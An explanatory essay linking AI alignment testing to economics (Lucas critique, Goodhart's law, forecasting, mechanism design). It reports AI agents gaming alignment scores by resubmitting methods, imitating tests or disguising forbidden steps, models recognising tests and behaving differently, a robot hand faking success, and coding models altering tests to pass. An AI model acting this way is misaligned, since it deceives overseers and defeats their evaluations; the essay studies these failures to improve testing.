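A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of $c$ over the tests, which is the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ values. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents had to improve on every test. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

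For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they helped in almost every comparison with Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke bad behaviour over conversations of several turns. The Petri results are the most convincing because nobody used them to choose the winners in these experiments. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the scores on the original tests are probably too high, since each winner was the best of about 150. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a random error of 2 points, the best would look about 5 points better than it really was.

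Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose a method for the same tests. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. But the agents' whole advantage was that they could try an idea, see the score and improve it, which the humans could not do. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of repeated testing than of who has better ideas. Agents that started from a human idea did about as well as those that chose their own direction, which suggests the same thing.

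Most of the agents' ideas were conventional. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following earlier published work. Greater variety of ideas was not associated with better scores. Mittasch's team also got their best results from variations on iron.

The measurement is the weak point, as in any screen. When the agents worked on only one test, their gains did not carry over to others. Ammonia in the outgoing gas is the product itself, but a score on a deception test is a stand-in for honesty, and a model can learn to pass the test without becoming honest. Some agents also cheated, trying to raise their scores without improving their methods. Chen and colleagues confirmed this in 39 of the 1,601 cases, mostly agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to get a lucky result. Others built training data that imitated the tests or described a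 forbidden step as something harmless. None of the winning methods came from cheating.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it reached a Petri score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. It used only about 2,400 training examples. This time, though, the agent was trying to raise the Petri score itself, so the result is weaker evidence than the earlier audits.

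### Failures that nobody has measured

The title of the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, leaves out the word "well-characterized" from the paper's title. That qualification is important because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, agents have no score to improve when a failure has no benchmark, either because it is new or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to test.

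A screen might still find a remedy by accident, if a method that makes a model more honest also fixes a problem nobody has noticed. The evidence so far does not show this, because the hidden tests measured the same failure as the visible ones. A method could also do harm by accident. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way when a request changes in ways that shouldn't matter, can reinforce bad tendencies the model already has. In the Opus experiment they therefore rejected any method that made one of the ten failures significantly worse, but they had no safeguard against making other failures worse.

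Researchers could test how well lucky cures carry over to other failures. They would let the agents work on nine failures, measure the tenth only at the end, and repeat this with each failure left out in turn. If the omitted failure usually improved, researchers would have some reason to expect the cures to help with unknown failures too. The test would be somewhat generous, because people already knew to look for all ten.

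Without a forecast, somebody has to notice a failure before anyone can screen for it. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast the next generation of AI models' failures from those of earlier generations and from the way developers train the new one. This is close to what Mendeleev did, and it would probably have the same strengths and weaknesses. If today's chatbots flatter their users, a forecaster might well predict that tomorrow's agents will exaggerate how much work they have finished. It would be much less likely to predict a failure unlike any seen before, as Mendeleev could not predict the lanthanides. Chen and colleagues also suggest software that turns a few recorded examples of a new failure into a test. Somebody would still have to notice the failure, but screening could start sooner.

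Some failures will also be slow to measure. Training 150 methods one after another takes about three days at 30 minutes each. If a failure appears only after an agent has worked for three days, checking each method once takes more than a year, unless a company can afford to run many checks at once.

A faulty measurement could be worse than none. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that automated research could go wrong even if no AI system sabotages it. On tasks that are hard to check, the results may look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents detect, so that developers wrongly believe they have aligned the next model. Mittasch's chemists could not have believed for long that a bad catalyst worked, because a factory using one produces no ammonia.

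## What happens when the thing modelled reacts to the model?

Iron speeds up ammonia production by the same amount whether or not a chemist is measuring it. People do react to models of their behaviour, and the standard example of this, the Lucas critique, involves a relation between inflation and unemployment.

### A trade-off that vanishes when used

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips reported that British wages had generally risen faster when unemployment was low, in data going back to 1861. Many economists then treated inflation as a price that a government could pay for permanently lower unemployment. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps objected that only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment. A simple version of their claim is

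$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

Here $u$ is unemployment, $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^e$ is the inflation that people expect, all in per cent. If workers agree their wages expecting prices to rise by 2%, and prices rise by 6% instead, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more people. Once workers expect 6%, they ask for higher pay and the extra jobs disappear. The table shows what happens when a government raises inflation from 2% to 6% and later reverses the decision.

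| Stage | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Just after inflation rises | 6% | 2% | 3% |
| After expectations catch up | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Just after inflation falls again | 2% | 6% | 7% |

An economist who had only seen years in which people expected 2% inflation would find that the line $u = 6 - 0.5\pi$ fit the data perfectly. The line predicts 3% unemployment for as long as inflation stays at 6%. But unemployment goes back to 5%, and the government has to accept a spell of 7% unemployment to bring inflation down.

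Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that almost any relation in the large economic models of his time could fail when policy changed. The constants in those models summarised people's decisions about spending, investing and setting prices. Those decisions depend on people's expectations, which depend on policy, so a new policy changes the constants.

In his own version of the Phillips curve, which relates prices to output, even the slope changes. A firm sees the price of its product rise and can't tell whether demand for that product has grown, which is a reason to make more, or all prices have gone up, which is not. Its best guess is that a share

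$$s = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

of any unexpected rise belongs to its own market, where $\tau^2$ is the variance of price differences between markets and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the general price level. If the two are equal, the firm responds to half the rise. If erratic policy makes $\sigma^2$ nine times as large as $\tau^2$, it responds to a tenth, and the trade-off becomes five times weaker.

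Ignoring such reactions can cause large errors. Lucas looked at estimates of how much a tax credit for new equipment would raise investment. The estimates assumed that firms expected the credit to last for ever, but firms that know it comes and goes hurry to buy while it lasts. For a credit that was typically off for five years and on for one, he calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large as if firms expected it to be permanent, though he thought that more realistic delays would reduce the figure somewhat.

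Lucas accepted that the big models made good short-term forecasts. Forecasters kept re-estimating the constants from recent data, which hid the slow drift. But he pointed out that a model can be accurate a few months ahead and still be useless for comparing policies, because the data don't cover the conditions being compared.

### Looking for something that stays fixed

Lucas proposed that economists treat a policy as a rule and estimate how people's behaviour varies with the rule. This works only if people know the rule, so he concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must tell them what it is. Economists therefore model preferences, such as how much people value spending now over spending later, and technology, meaning what firms can produce from given labour and machines, because policy presumably changes neither. They then calculate what people with those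 preferences would do under each policy. In the example above, they would work out that people will come to expect 6% inflation, which gives the correct long-run answer of 5% unemployment.

Central banks now use large models of this type, called dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models. In *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2007) tested whether the supposedly fixed numbers in one of them were constant. They fitted the model to 184 quarters of American data, letting one number at a time drift. The numbers that describe how slowly firms and households adjust prices and wages did drift, and adjustment was faster when inflation was higher. One would expect this if people decide how often to change prices partly based on inflation, and it means that these numbers depend on policy.

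Timothy Cogley (2008), in his *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, objected that whenever the original paper let the price-setting parameters drift, it held the central bank's behaviour constant. There is evidence that this behaviour changed around 1980, so a real change in policy could have shown up as a false change in price-setting. When he and Argia Sbordone allowed the bank's inflation target to move, they found that constant price-setting parameters fitted the data well. The objection is strong, but Cogley regards the question as open.

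Numbers that a model treats as fixed can also change for a simpler reason, because an average over different people does not behave like one person. In *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Policy-(In)variance of DSGE Model Parameters*, Chang, Kim and Schorfheide simulated an economy of many different people under several tax and spending policies. They then fitted the usual model, in which one representative household stands for everyone. The household's estimated preferences changed with the policy, and the resulting errors in predicting the effects of policy were large compared with the model's uncertainty estimates.

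Economists have become more modest as a result. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) describes two approaches. Economists can simulate a policy as a series of surprises, which is sensible for small changes over short periods, before people notice the pattern. Or they can estimate how people respond to announcements about future policy. The second approach withstands the Lucas critique in a large class of models if the data contain enough distinct announcements.

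Neural networks that learn to predict an economy have the same weakness as the old models. Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, trained networks on data from simulated economies. They were accurate under familiar conditions but made large errors under extreme shocks. Training them on data simulated under many policies made their errors 10 to 280 times smaller when a policy change moved the economy into unfamiliar conditions. The extra data came from the same equations as the correct answers used to measure those errors, so a central bank would gain this much only if its equations were right.

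### Goodhart's law and performative prediction

The British economist Charles Goodhart had made a related point about money supply targets in a 1975 paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference. According to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, he said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Suppose growth in a certain kind of bank deposit has always preceded inflation, so the central bank limits those deposits. Banks and customers move the money into other accounts, and the deposits fall without reducing inflation. Goodhart's law is now usually stated in a shorter form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

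Lucas's argument is about people's expectations, while Goodhart's is about a measure that comes apart from what it stood for. Juan Perdomo and co-authors gave a more general treatment of predictions that change what they predict in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results when someone deploys a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the loss of that model on an example $z$. A model $\theta_{PS}$ is performatively stable if

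$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

No other model would do better on the data that results from deploying this one. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) interprets this as an equilibrium, because the person who deployed the model has no reason to switch.

Suppose an app forecasts the journey time on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the forecast is long. If the app forecasts $\theta$ minutes, the average journey takes $60 - 0.5\theta$ minutes. A forecast of 60 leads to journeys of 30 minutes. The app is then retrained to forecast 30, and journeys take 45. With further retraining, the forecast moves to 45, 37.5 and 41.25, and settles at the stable value of 40. If drivers reacted three times as strongly, so that journeys took $60-1.5\theta$ minutes, the same retraining would never settle. A forecast of 30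 would lead to journeys of 15 minutes, then 37.5, then about 4. Perdomo and co-authors proved that retraining converges if the loss is well behaved and the population's reaction is weak enough, and that it can fail otherwise.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be far from the best one. Suppose that longer forecasts also make traffic more regular, so that the variance of journey times is 180 at a forecast of 40 minutes and 162 at a forecast of 42. At 40, the average squared error is 180. At 42, journeys average 39 minutes, so the error is $3^2 + 162 = 171$. The 42-minute forecast is more accurate overall, even though it is 3 minutes too long on average, but retraining the app on the resulting data would move the forecast away from 42.

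The mathematics needs adapting for neural networks, whose loss has many minima. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) defines the population's reaction in terms of the network's predictions rather than its weights. This makes sense because drivers respond to the forecast itself.

### How tests of AI models stop working

People who test language models meet several versions of this problem, and it helps to keep them apart.

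Developers often train a network to score well on a measure of what they want. Paul Christiano and co-authors once trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by rewarding it whenever people watching judged that it had succeeded. The hand learned to look as if it were grasping the object. People's judgments had been a reasonable measure of grasping before the training, but the training made them a bad one. This is almost exactly Goodhart's law, except that gradient descent changed the behaviour being measured, rather than banks and their customers as in the original.

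Published tests can also enter the training data. A model that has seen the questions may answer them correctly without having the ability the test was meant to measure. Similarly, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 behaved well on the original wording of a published alignment experiment but badly on reworded versions. METR took this as a sign that alignment training had fitted those prompts too closely.

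Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is different because it can make a test misleading even if the model's weights stay the same. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) compare it to the diesel cars that Volkswagen programmed to switch to a low-emission mode during official tests. They stress that the comparison doesn't require a model to have consciousness or desires, since a car has neither.

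| Problem | What changes | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Training against a measure | The weights, during training | A different measure of the same goal, which nobody trained on |
| Published tests in the training data | The weights, during training | New or reworded questions |
| Evaluation awareness | The behaviour, with the same weights | A comparison with ordinary use |

Kovařík and colleagues use a small calculation to show how much the evidence from a test depends on the model not reacting to it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a coding assistant is misaligned, and that a misaligned one would write insecure code in 1% of tasks. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about $0.99^{1000}$, or 1 in 23,000. But if a misaligned assistant would recognise every test and behave well only then, the chance is still 50% after 1,000 passes.

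Intermediate cases are closer to the second result than one might expect. If the assistant recognises 90% of the tests, only 100 of the 1,000 are informative, and the chance of misalignment falls to about 27%. If it recognises 99%, only ten are informative, and the chance is still about 47%. In that case, another 1,000 tests of the same kind would barely lower it.

### Measurements of evaluation awareness

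The most direct way to find out whether a model can tell a test from real use is to ask it. In 2025, Joe Needham and co-authors collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and had models judge which were which. The score was the chance of rating a random test as more test-like than a random real case, so guessing gives 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both did better on agent tasks, where details such as file names give more clues. The experiment shows how well models can tell the difference when asked, but not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

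Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can count how often that reasoning mentions a test. In Anthropic's audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) mentioned one 10–15% of the time, compared with 1–3% for earlier models. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also found increases in OpenAI's models, reportedly from 2% to 20.6% in one training run. Training meant to make models safer raised the rate, and so did ordinary capabilities training. In one set of Anthropic's scenarios that closely resembled some used in training, Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 20% to 80% late in training.

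These counts depend on the model mentioning the test. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, looked inside several open reasoning models instead. They used a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each of a network's internal numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If $h$ is the list of internal numbers and $w$ the list of probe weights, a high value of $w\cdot h$ indicates that the network is treating the input as a test. Researchers can then steer the network by replacing $h$ with

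$$h + \alpha w$$

where a positive $\alpha$ strengthens the signal and a negative one weakens it. Steering is more informative than counting, because the weights and the prompt stay the same and only the signal changes. Abdelnabi and Salem found that it significantly changed how safely the models behaved, and that the effect differed between models. A tester therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a standard amount from every score.

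In 2026 Anthropic used probes on its Claude Mythos model and found signs that the model recognised a test in about 7.6% of the turns in its behavioural audits. In most of those cases, the model's written reasoning did not mention a test. A probe can respond to something that merely accompanies recognition, such as formal wording, so the 7.6% is a rough figure. If it is approximately right, counting written mentions of a test misses most cases of recognition.

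Models do not always behave better when they recognise a test. Xiong and co-authors (2025) rewrote test prompts to look like ordinary requests while keeping their meaning, and gave both versions to leading models. With the rewritten prompts, deceptive answers fell by about 25% on average and honest ones rose by about 13%. One possible reason, which Abdelnabi and Salem also mention, is that a model may go along with a harmful request more readily when nothing real seems to be at stake. The rewritten prompts were also shorter and less structured, which could account for part of the difference. Tests can therefore make a model look either more dangerous or safer than it is, and testers usually do not know which.

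In extreme cases, testers can learn very little. Apollo Research examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and found so much evaluation awareness that it did not expect to get much evidence about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

### Can developers change the reaction?

The Lucas critique applies to people because they hold expectations, which a central bank can influence but not set. A network's reaction to a test comes partly from training that its developers chose. Sonnet 4.5's jump from 20% to 80% happened on scenarios that resembled its training material, so Anthropic could presumably have avoided part of it by keeping the test scenarios and training material separate. Alexa Pan and Ryan Greenblatt argue that developers should train on tests of misalignment only if they can show that most of the improvement is genuine, and they expect this to be hard to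 show.

Developers can also make tests harder for models to recognise. OpenAI built one from real user requests with identifying details removed, and its models could barely distinguish it from actual use. Economists can't run an experiment that people mistake for the economy. They have no equivalent of steering either, which for the Phillips curve would mean rerunning a decade of inflation with everyone's expectations held at 2%.

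These advantages are limited because evaluation awareness also rises during ordinary training. Probes have found more of it in larger models, so developers who never train on a test will probably still have to deal with it. Developers want a capable model to recognise the situation it is in, and recognising a test is much like recognising any other situation.

Training a network to stop recognising tests would require a measure of recognition, and Goodhart's law applies to that measure too. If developers penalise written mentions of tests, the mentions may stop while the recognition continues. Nobody knows yet whether such training would remove the recognition or only hide it. For the same reason, probes are probably more useful for checking a network than as training targets.

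Lucas's remedy is even harder to copy. Economists assume that preferences stay the same when policy changes, and critics can test that assumption. In a network, training plays the role of policy, and it can change everything, including whatever corresponds to preferences. The weights stay fixed after training, which is more stability than economists ever get. But economists can calculate spending from preferences, while nobody can work out from the weights how a network will behave in a new situation.

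One part of Lucas's advice does carry over, which is to measure behaviour under the rules that would actually apply. Developers could do this by reviewing a random sample of a model's real work after release, since real requests contain no sign of being a test. If a model fails in one task out of 10,000 and reviewers look at 1% of ten million tasks, they should see about ten of the 1,000 failures. The other 990 will also have happened by then, so this method suits only faults that people can repair afterwards.

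## Why do economists design markets better than they forecast recessions?

People's reactions to policy spoil many economic forecasts, but an economist who writes the rules of a market can use those reactions. Economists have been much better at writing such rules than at forecasting recessions.

### Recessions that forecasters missed

*The Arcane Art of Predicting Recessions* (Loungani 2000) reports that private forecasters predicted only two of the world's 60 recessions in the 1990s a year in advance, and that two-thirds were still undetected seven months before they occurred. In late August 1990, a month after a recession had begun in the United States, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan told colleagues that people who thought one had begun were "reasonably certain to be wrong". Loungani (2001) examined forecasts from 1989 to 1998 and called the record of failure "virtually unblemished".

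*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) gives a larger count, for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It defines a recession as a year when output fell, giving 153 recessions and 1,153 other years. The forecasts in the table are averages over many private forecasters.

| Forecast made in | Recessions predicted (of 153) | False alarms (in 1,153 other years) |
|---|---|---|
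| April of the year before | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 |

Forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were about equally bad.

The count is a little unfair, because a forecast of average growth can stay positive even when a recession is fairly likely. Suppose the economy grows by 3% in a normal year and shrinks by 3% in a recession. A forecaster who thinks a recession is 40% likely, more than three times the usual rate, should still forecast growth of 0.6%. But the early forecasts reflected little concern about a recession. In the spring before a recession year, the average forecast was almost the same as for any other year, and it began to fall only around the middle of that year.

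Forecasters may miss recessions because they lack the information or because they lack a reason to use it. Gary Shilling, a private forecaster, suggested the second reason when he told a magazine that "whistle-blowers are unemployable". An and colleagues found that forecasters miss booms in much the same way as recessions, and take this as some evidence that the problem is information. The evidence is weak, because a forecaster who is afraid to stand out would miss booms too.

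### Recessions that never came

Recent errors have mostly been in the other direction. *How We Missed the Recent Inflation Surge* (Koch and Noureldin, 2023) describes how forecasters, including the IMF's, repeatedly underestimated inflation in 2021 and early 2022. Central banks raised interest rates to bring it down, and most economists then expected a recession.

In October 2022 Bloomberg Economics put the chance of an American recession within a year at 100%, according to Axios' *Why everyone was so wrong about the 2023 economy* (2023). Fortune (2023) reports that 70% of the economists in a Bloomberg poll that December expected one. Forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022) expected growth of 0.7% in 2023 and gave each quarter a 43 to 49% chance of a contraction. The economy grew in all four quarters, and a year later the Philadelphia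 Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2023) put the year's growth at 2.4%. The Brier score of those four probabilities is 0.22, hardly better than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. However, four quarters of one year are little more than one test.

In 2025 many forecasters expected President Trump's tariffs to cause a recession. That spring, the Philadelphia panel saw a 36% chance of a contraction in the third quarter, and cut that to 23% in the next survey (Philadelphia Fed (2025)). Output grew at an annual rate of 4.4% that quarter, according to the official figures in the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate)* (2026). In the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2025), the panel forecast growth of 1.8% for 2026, and output grew at annual rates of 2.5% and 2.2% in the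 first two quarters. In Chinn's *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* (2026), the forecasters again see continued growth and little risk of a contraction. This is only mildly reassuring, because forecasters also expected growth before nearly all of the 153 recessions.

Economists forecast better at short range. Staff at the European Central Bank (ECB) found that their growth forecasts for the next quarter had been remarkably accurate since the start of the pandemic, except for parts of 2021. In late 2025 the Philadelphia panel expected growth of 1.9% for that year, and the BEA later measured 2.1%. But most of the year was already over, so the panel was partly estimating growth that had already happened.

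Recoveries look easier to forecast than recessions, but much of this apparent skill is optimism that turned out to be right. San Francisco Fed (2002) gives an average error of about 0.3 percentage points for forecasts made at the start of a recovery year, against almost 2 for those made at the start of a recession year. But IMF forecasters have predicted a recovery in the year after a recession began about 90% of the time, whether or not one followed.

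### An auction that needs no forecast

Mechanism design means choosing the rules of an interaction so that participants pursuing their own interests produce a desired result. In a second-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose a painting is worth 10 to Ann, 7 to Ben and 4 to Cat. If they all bid those amounts, Ann wins, pays 7 and gains 3. Bidding 8 would not help her, because she would still pay 7, and by bidding 6 she would lose the painting. Ben gains nothing with his bid of 7, but to win he would have to bid more than 10, and he would then pay 10 for something worth 7 to him. In general, a bidder with value $v$ who bids $b$ against a highest rival bid of $m$ gains

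$$\begin{cases} v-m & \text{if } b>m\\ 0 & \text{if } b<m\end{cases}$$

Ann wants to win whenever $v$ is greater than $m$, and she can make sure of that by bidding $v$, whatever $m$ turns out to be, so she does not have to guess what Ben will do. The designer can also be confident that the painting will go to the person who values it most without predicting the bids.

If the winner paid her own bid, Ann would gain nothing by bidding 10. She would want to bid slightly more than Ben, but she does not know his bid. Theorists can tell her what to bid if they make assumptions about what the bidders believe. For example, if all three values are equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, and everyone knows this, each bidder should offer two-thirds of her value, so Ann would bid about 6.7. If she wrongly thought that her rivals were timid, she might bid 4 and lose to Ben.

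The guarantee covers who wins but not how much they pay. New Zealand sold radio spectrum by second-price auction in 1990, and the economist John McMillan later described the results. One firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, the second-highest bid. The government's advisers had forecast revenue of NZ$240 million, but the sale raised NZ$36 million. A minimum price would have prevented the worst cases. The advisers' forecast was as bad as most recession forecasts, and the auction raised so little because its designers had relied on strong competition.

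Theory is also limited for larger auctions. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep mechanism design* that guarantees of honest bidding depend on strong assumptions, and that economists have only partly worked out the best auction for two bidders and two items.

### Doctors, radio licences and kidneys

Alvin Roth shared the 2012 Nobel prize in economics for his work on market design. His paper *The Economist as Engineer* (2002) argues that designers should work like bridge builders, starting from simple theory and using experiments and computer simulations to deal with the complications it leaves out. Its main example is the market for newly qualified American doctors.

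In the 1940s hospitals competed for new doctors by hiring them earlier and earlier, in some cases about two years before they graduated. Since the early 1950s a central clearinghouse has matched them instead, after students and hospitals rank each other. In one version of the procedure, each student applies to her first choice, and each hospital provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to the number it has room for, and rejects the others. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and a hospital can drop someone it was keeping if an applicant it ranks higher arrives. This continues until no rejected student has anywhere left to apply.

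The result is stable, meaning that no student and hospital would both prefer each other to the matches they got. If a student prefers City Hospital to her own match, she must have already applied there, and City rejected her for students it preferred.

Several British regions introduced matching schemes in the 1960s and 1970s, and some of them failed. Newcastle multiplied the student's ranking of a hospital by the hospital's ranking of the student, and filled posts starting with the lowest product. Suppose a hospital with one post ranks Dora first and she ranks it fourth, so their product is 4. Evan ranks the hospital first and it ranks him third, so his product is 3 and he gets the post. If Dora's three favourites also reject her, she ends up at a hospital she ranks lower, although she and the first hospital prefer each other to the matches they got. Doctors and hospitals in Newcastle learned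 to avoid such results by making private agreements in advance, and the region abandoned the scheme.

Birmingham and Sheffield also dropped unstable schemes, while Edinburgh and Cardiff kept stable ones. Unstable schemes survived at Cambridge and the London Hospital, so they do not always fail. John Kagel and Roth then compared the two kinds of scheme in a laboratory, which removed the other differences between British regions, and found that the stable one was better at stopping early deals.

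Roth and Elliott Peranson redesigned the American match in the 1990s. By then many doctors were applying as couples who wanted jobs in the same city, and with couples a stable match may not exist. Roth and Peranson ran new procedures on the preference lists from earlier years and learned two things they could not have learned from theory. The procedures found a stable match every time, and whether students or hospitals did the applying made a difference to only about one applicant in a thousand.

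The United States began auctioning radio licences in 1994. A phone company may want a licence for one city only if it can also get the next city, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sold many licences at once, over many rounds, and made the bids public. Economists including Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson proposed the design. Under its rules, companies that stopped bidding lost the right to bid later, so they couldn't wait and watch the others bid. The first auction raised $617 million for ten licences.

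Bidders found a weakness in the FCC's auctions within a few years. US West wanted a rival called McLeod to stop bidding for Rochester, Minnesota, market number 378. It bid against McLeod for licences in Iowa, using amounts that ended in 378, and McLeod gave up on Rochester. The FCC later made bidders choose from a list of preset amounts, so they could no longer signal with the last digits.

Kidney exchange came after Roth's paper. A person willing to give a kidney to a spouse may have the wrong blood type. If a donor of type A has a spouse of type B, and another couple has the opposite problem, they can swap. Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver worked out how to arrange such swaps, and surgeons in New England began using their methods soon afterwards. At first the surgeons did all the operations in a swap at once, because nobody can legally force a donor to go ahead after his wife has received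 her kidney. Later they also used chains that start with a volunteer who has no particular recipient. Each couple in a chain receives a kidney before giving one, so if someone backs out, no couple has given a kidney without receiving one.

Kidney exchanges now account for roughly a thousand American transplants a year. The number could be higher, but hospitals have an incentive to match their easy cases themselves and send only the difficult ones to the national programmes. The first designs largely overlooked this incentive, treating hospitals as if they were doctors with a shared goal.

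### What makes design easier

A market designer sets the rules, so she can block behaviour that she could not have predicted. Once the FCC had restricted the bids in its auctions, it did not need to predict which companies would have sent coded messages through them. A finance minister, by contrast, cannot stop households from expecting inflation.

Market designers also work on a smaller scale than forecasters. The medical match had about 20,000 posts to fill a year when Roth and Peranson redesigned it, and they could rerun it on a computer. Because the match happens every year, faults soon show up and the organisers can fix them. A country has a recession in only about one year out of eight, and the causes differ somewhat each time.

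Participants usually understand what is at stake, and organisers can truthfully tell students in the medical match that nearly all of them can safely rank hospitals in order of preference. Some people don't believe such advice. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer found that roughly a fifth of applicants in Israel's match for graduate psychology programmes made choices that could only hurt them, such as ranking a place without a scholarship above the same place with one.

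Market designers look better than forecasters in this comparison because they are judged on narrower questions. For example, the match that assigns new doctors to hospitals cannot help rural hospitals that fail to fill their posts. Roth proved that, in the basic model without couples, a hospital with unfilled posts in one stable match gets the same doctors in every other stable match. A government that wants more rural doctors has to change something outside the match, such as their pay, and predicting the effect of higher pay is an ordinary forecasting problem.

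### Incentives for networks

The AI equivalent of market design would be to choose training rewards, contracts and auditing institutions, and to rely less on predicting what a network will do. *Learning From Learning Machines* (LaCroix and Bengio, 2020) compares networks to companies. Both adapt to increase some measure of success, such as reward or profit, under constraints that others set.

Explicit constraints cause a predictable problem because the best solution often lies exactly on the limit. Suppose a factory saves a dollar for every kilogram of waste it puts in a river, and the law allows 100 kilograms a day. The factory will put in 100. If the river can take only 90, the factory does harm every day without breaking the law. LaCroix and Bengio support this with a theorem about linear problems, and acknowledge that it does not hold for every other kind. They recommend less explicit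 standards, such as legal principles that human judges interpret, because networks have learned skills, such as translation, that nobody managed to reduce to a short set of rules.

They are right that no one can write morality down as a list, but a network can exploit human judges just as it can exploit a written rule. For example, a simulated robot hand trained on people's judgments, rather than an explicit rule, learned to look as if it were grasping an object.

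Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare rewards to employment contracts in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). No contract covers everything, but a worker paid for each box she carries across a room will still walk around a vase in her way, because she knows that her employer, and if necessary a court, would object to her breaking it. A robot rewarded only for each box has no reason to avoid the vase. They conclude that developers should not expect to write a complete reward, and that AI systems will need some equivalent of the norms and institutions that fill the gaps in human contracts.

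Economists have studied how strong an incentive should be when it covers only part of the job. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a fixed salary can be better than a bonus if the bonus would draw effort away from work that is hard to measure. Developers face a similar choice when they train a language model with rewards. They often add a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of an answer $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

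$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose that before training, a coding model cheats on 1% of its tasks by altering the tests its code has to pass, and that cheating earns one point more than honest work. Training raises this rate to about 2.7% with $\beta = 1$ and to about 60% with $\beta = 0.2$. Weakening the incentive by raising $\beta$ therefore limits the damage from a bad measure, but it also reduces the benefit of a good one.

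Developers can also audit a network's answers. If reviewers check one answer in 50 and catch half of the cheating in those, a cheating answer has a 1% chance of a penalty, so the penalty must be more than 100 times the gain from cheating. A tax office makes the same calculation. It can work for a network during training because the penalty changes the weights. After release the weights usually stay fixed, and a penalty has no effect unless training has already made the network's behaviour depend on penalties.

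The choice of rules affects programs as well as people. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a study in which learning programs bid against each other repeatedly. The programs colluded more often when the winner paid its own bid than when it paid the second-highest. When winners paid their own bids, telling the programs the lowest bid that would have won made them compete harder.

### Preferences that nobody knows

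Mechanism design usually assumes that participants have a known kind of preference. The auctioneer does not know that the painting is worth 10 to Ann, but he assumes that she cares only about her own gain, which is her value minus the price. Suppose Ben, who values the painting at 7, also enjoys seeing Ann pay more. If he is fairly sure that she will bid 10, he can bid 9, lose, and make her pay 9 instead of 7. Bidding his value is no longer his best choice, and the auctioneer can't tell this from the rules.

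Tacchetti and colleagues say that even human preferences are hard to model accurately. Developers do not know whether a network has anything like stable preferences, let alone what kind. Choosing the reward is not enough to tell them, because networks that earn the same reward in training may behave differently elsewhere, as the three toy functions did. This is a serious objection to any scheme that relies on a network responding to incentives after training.

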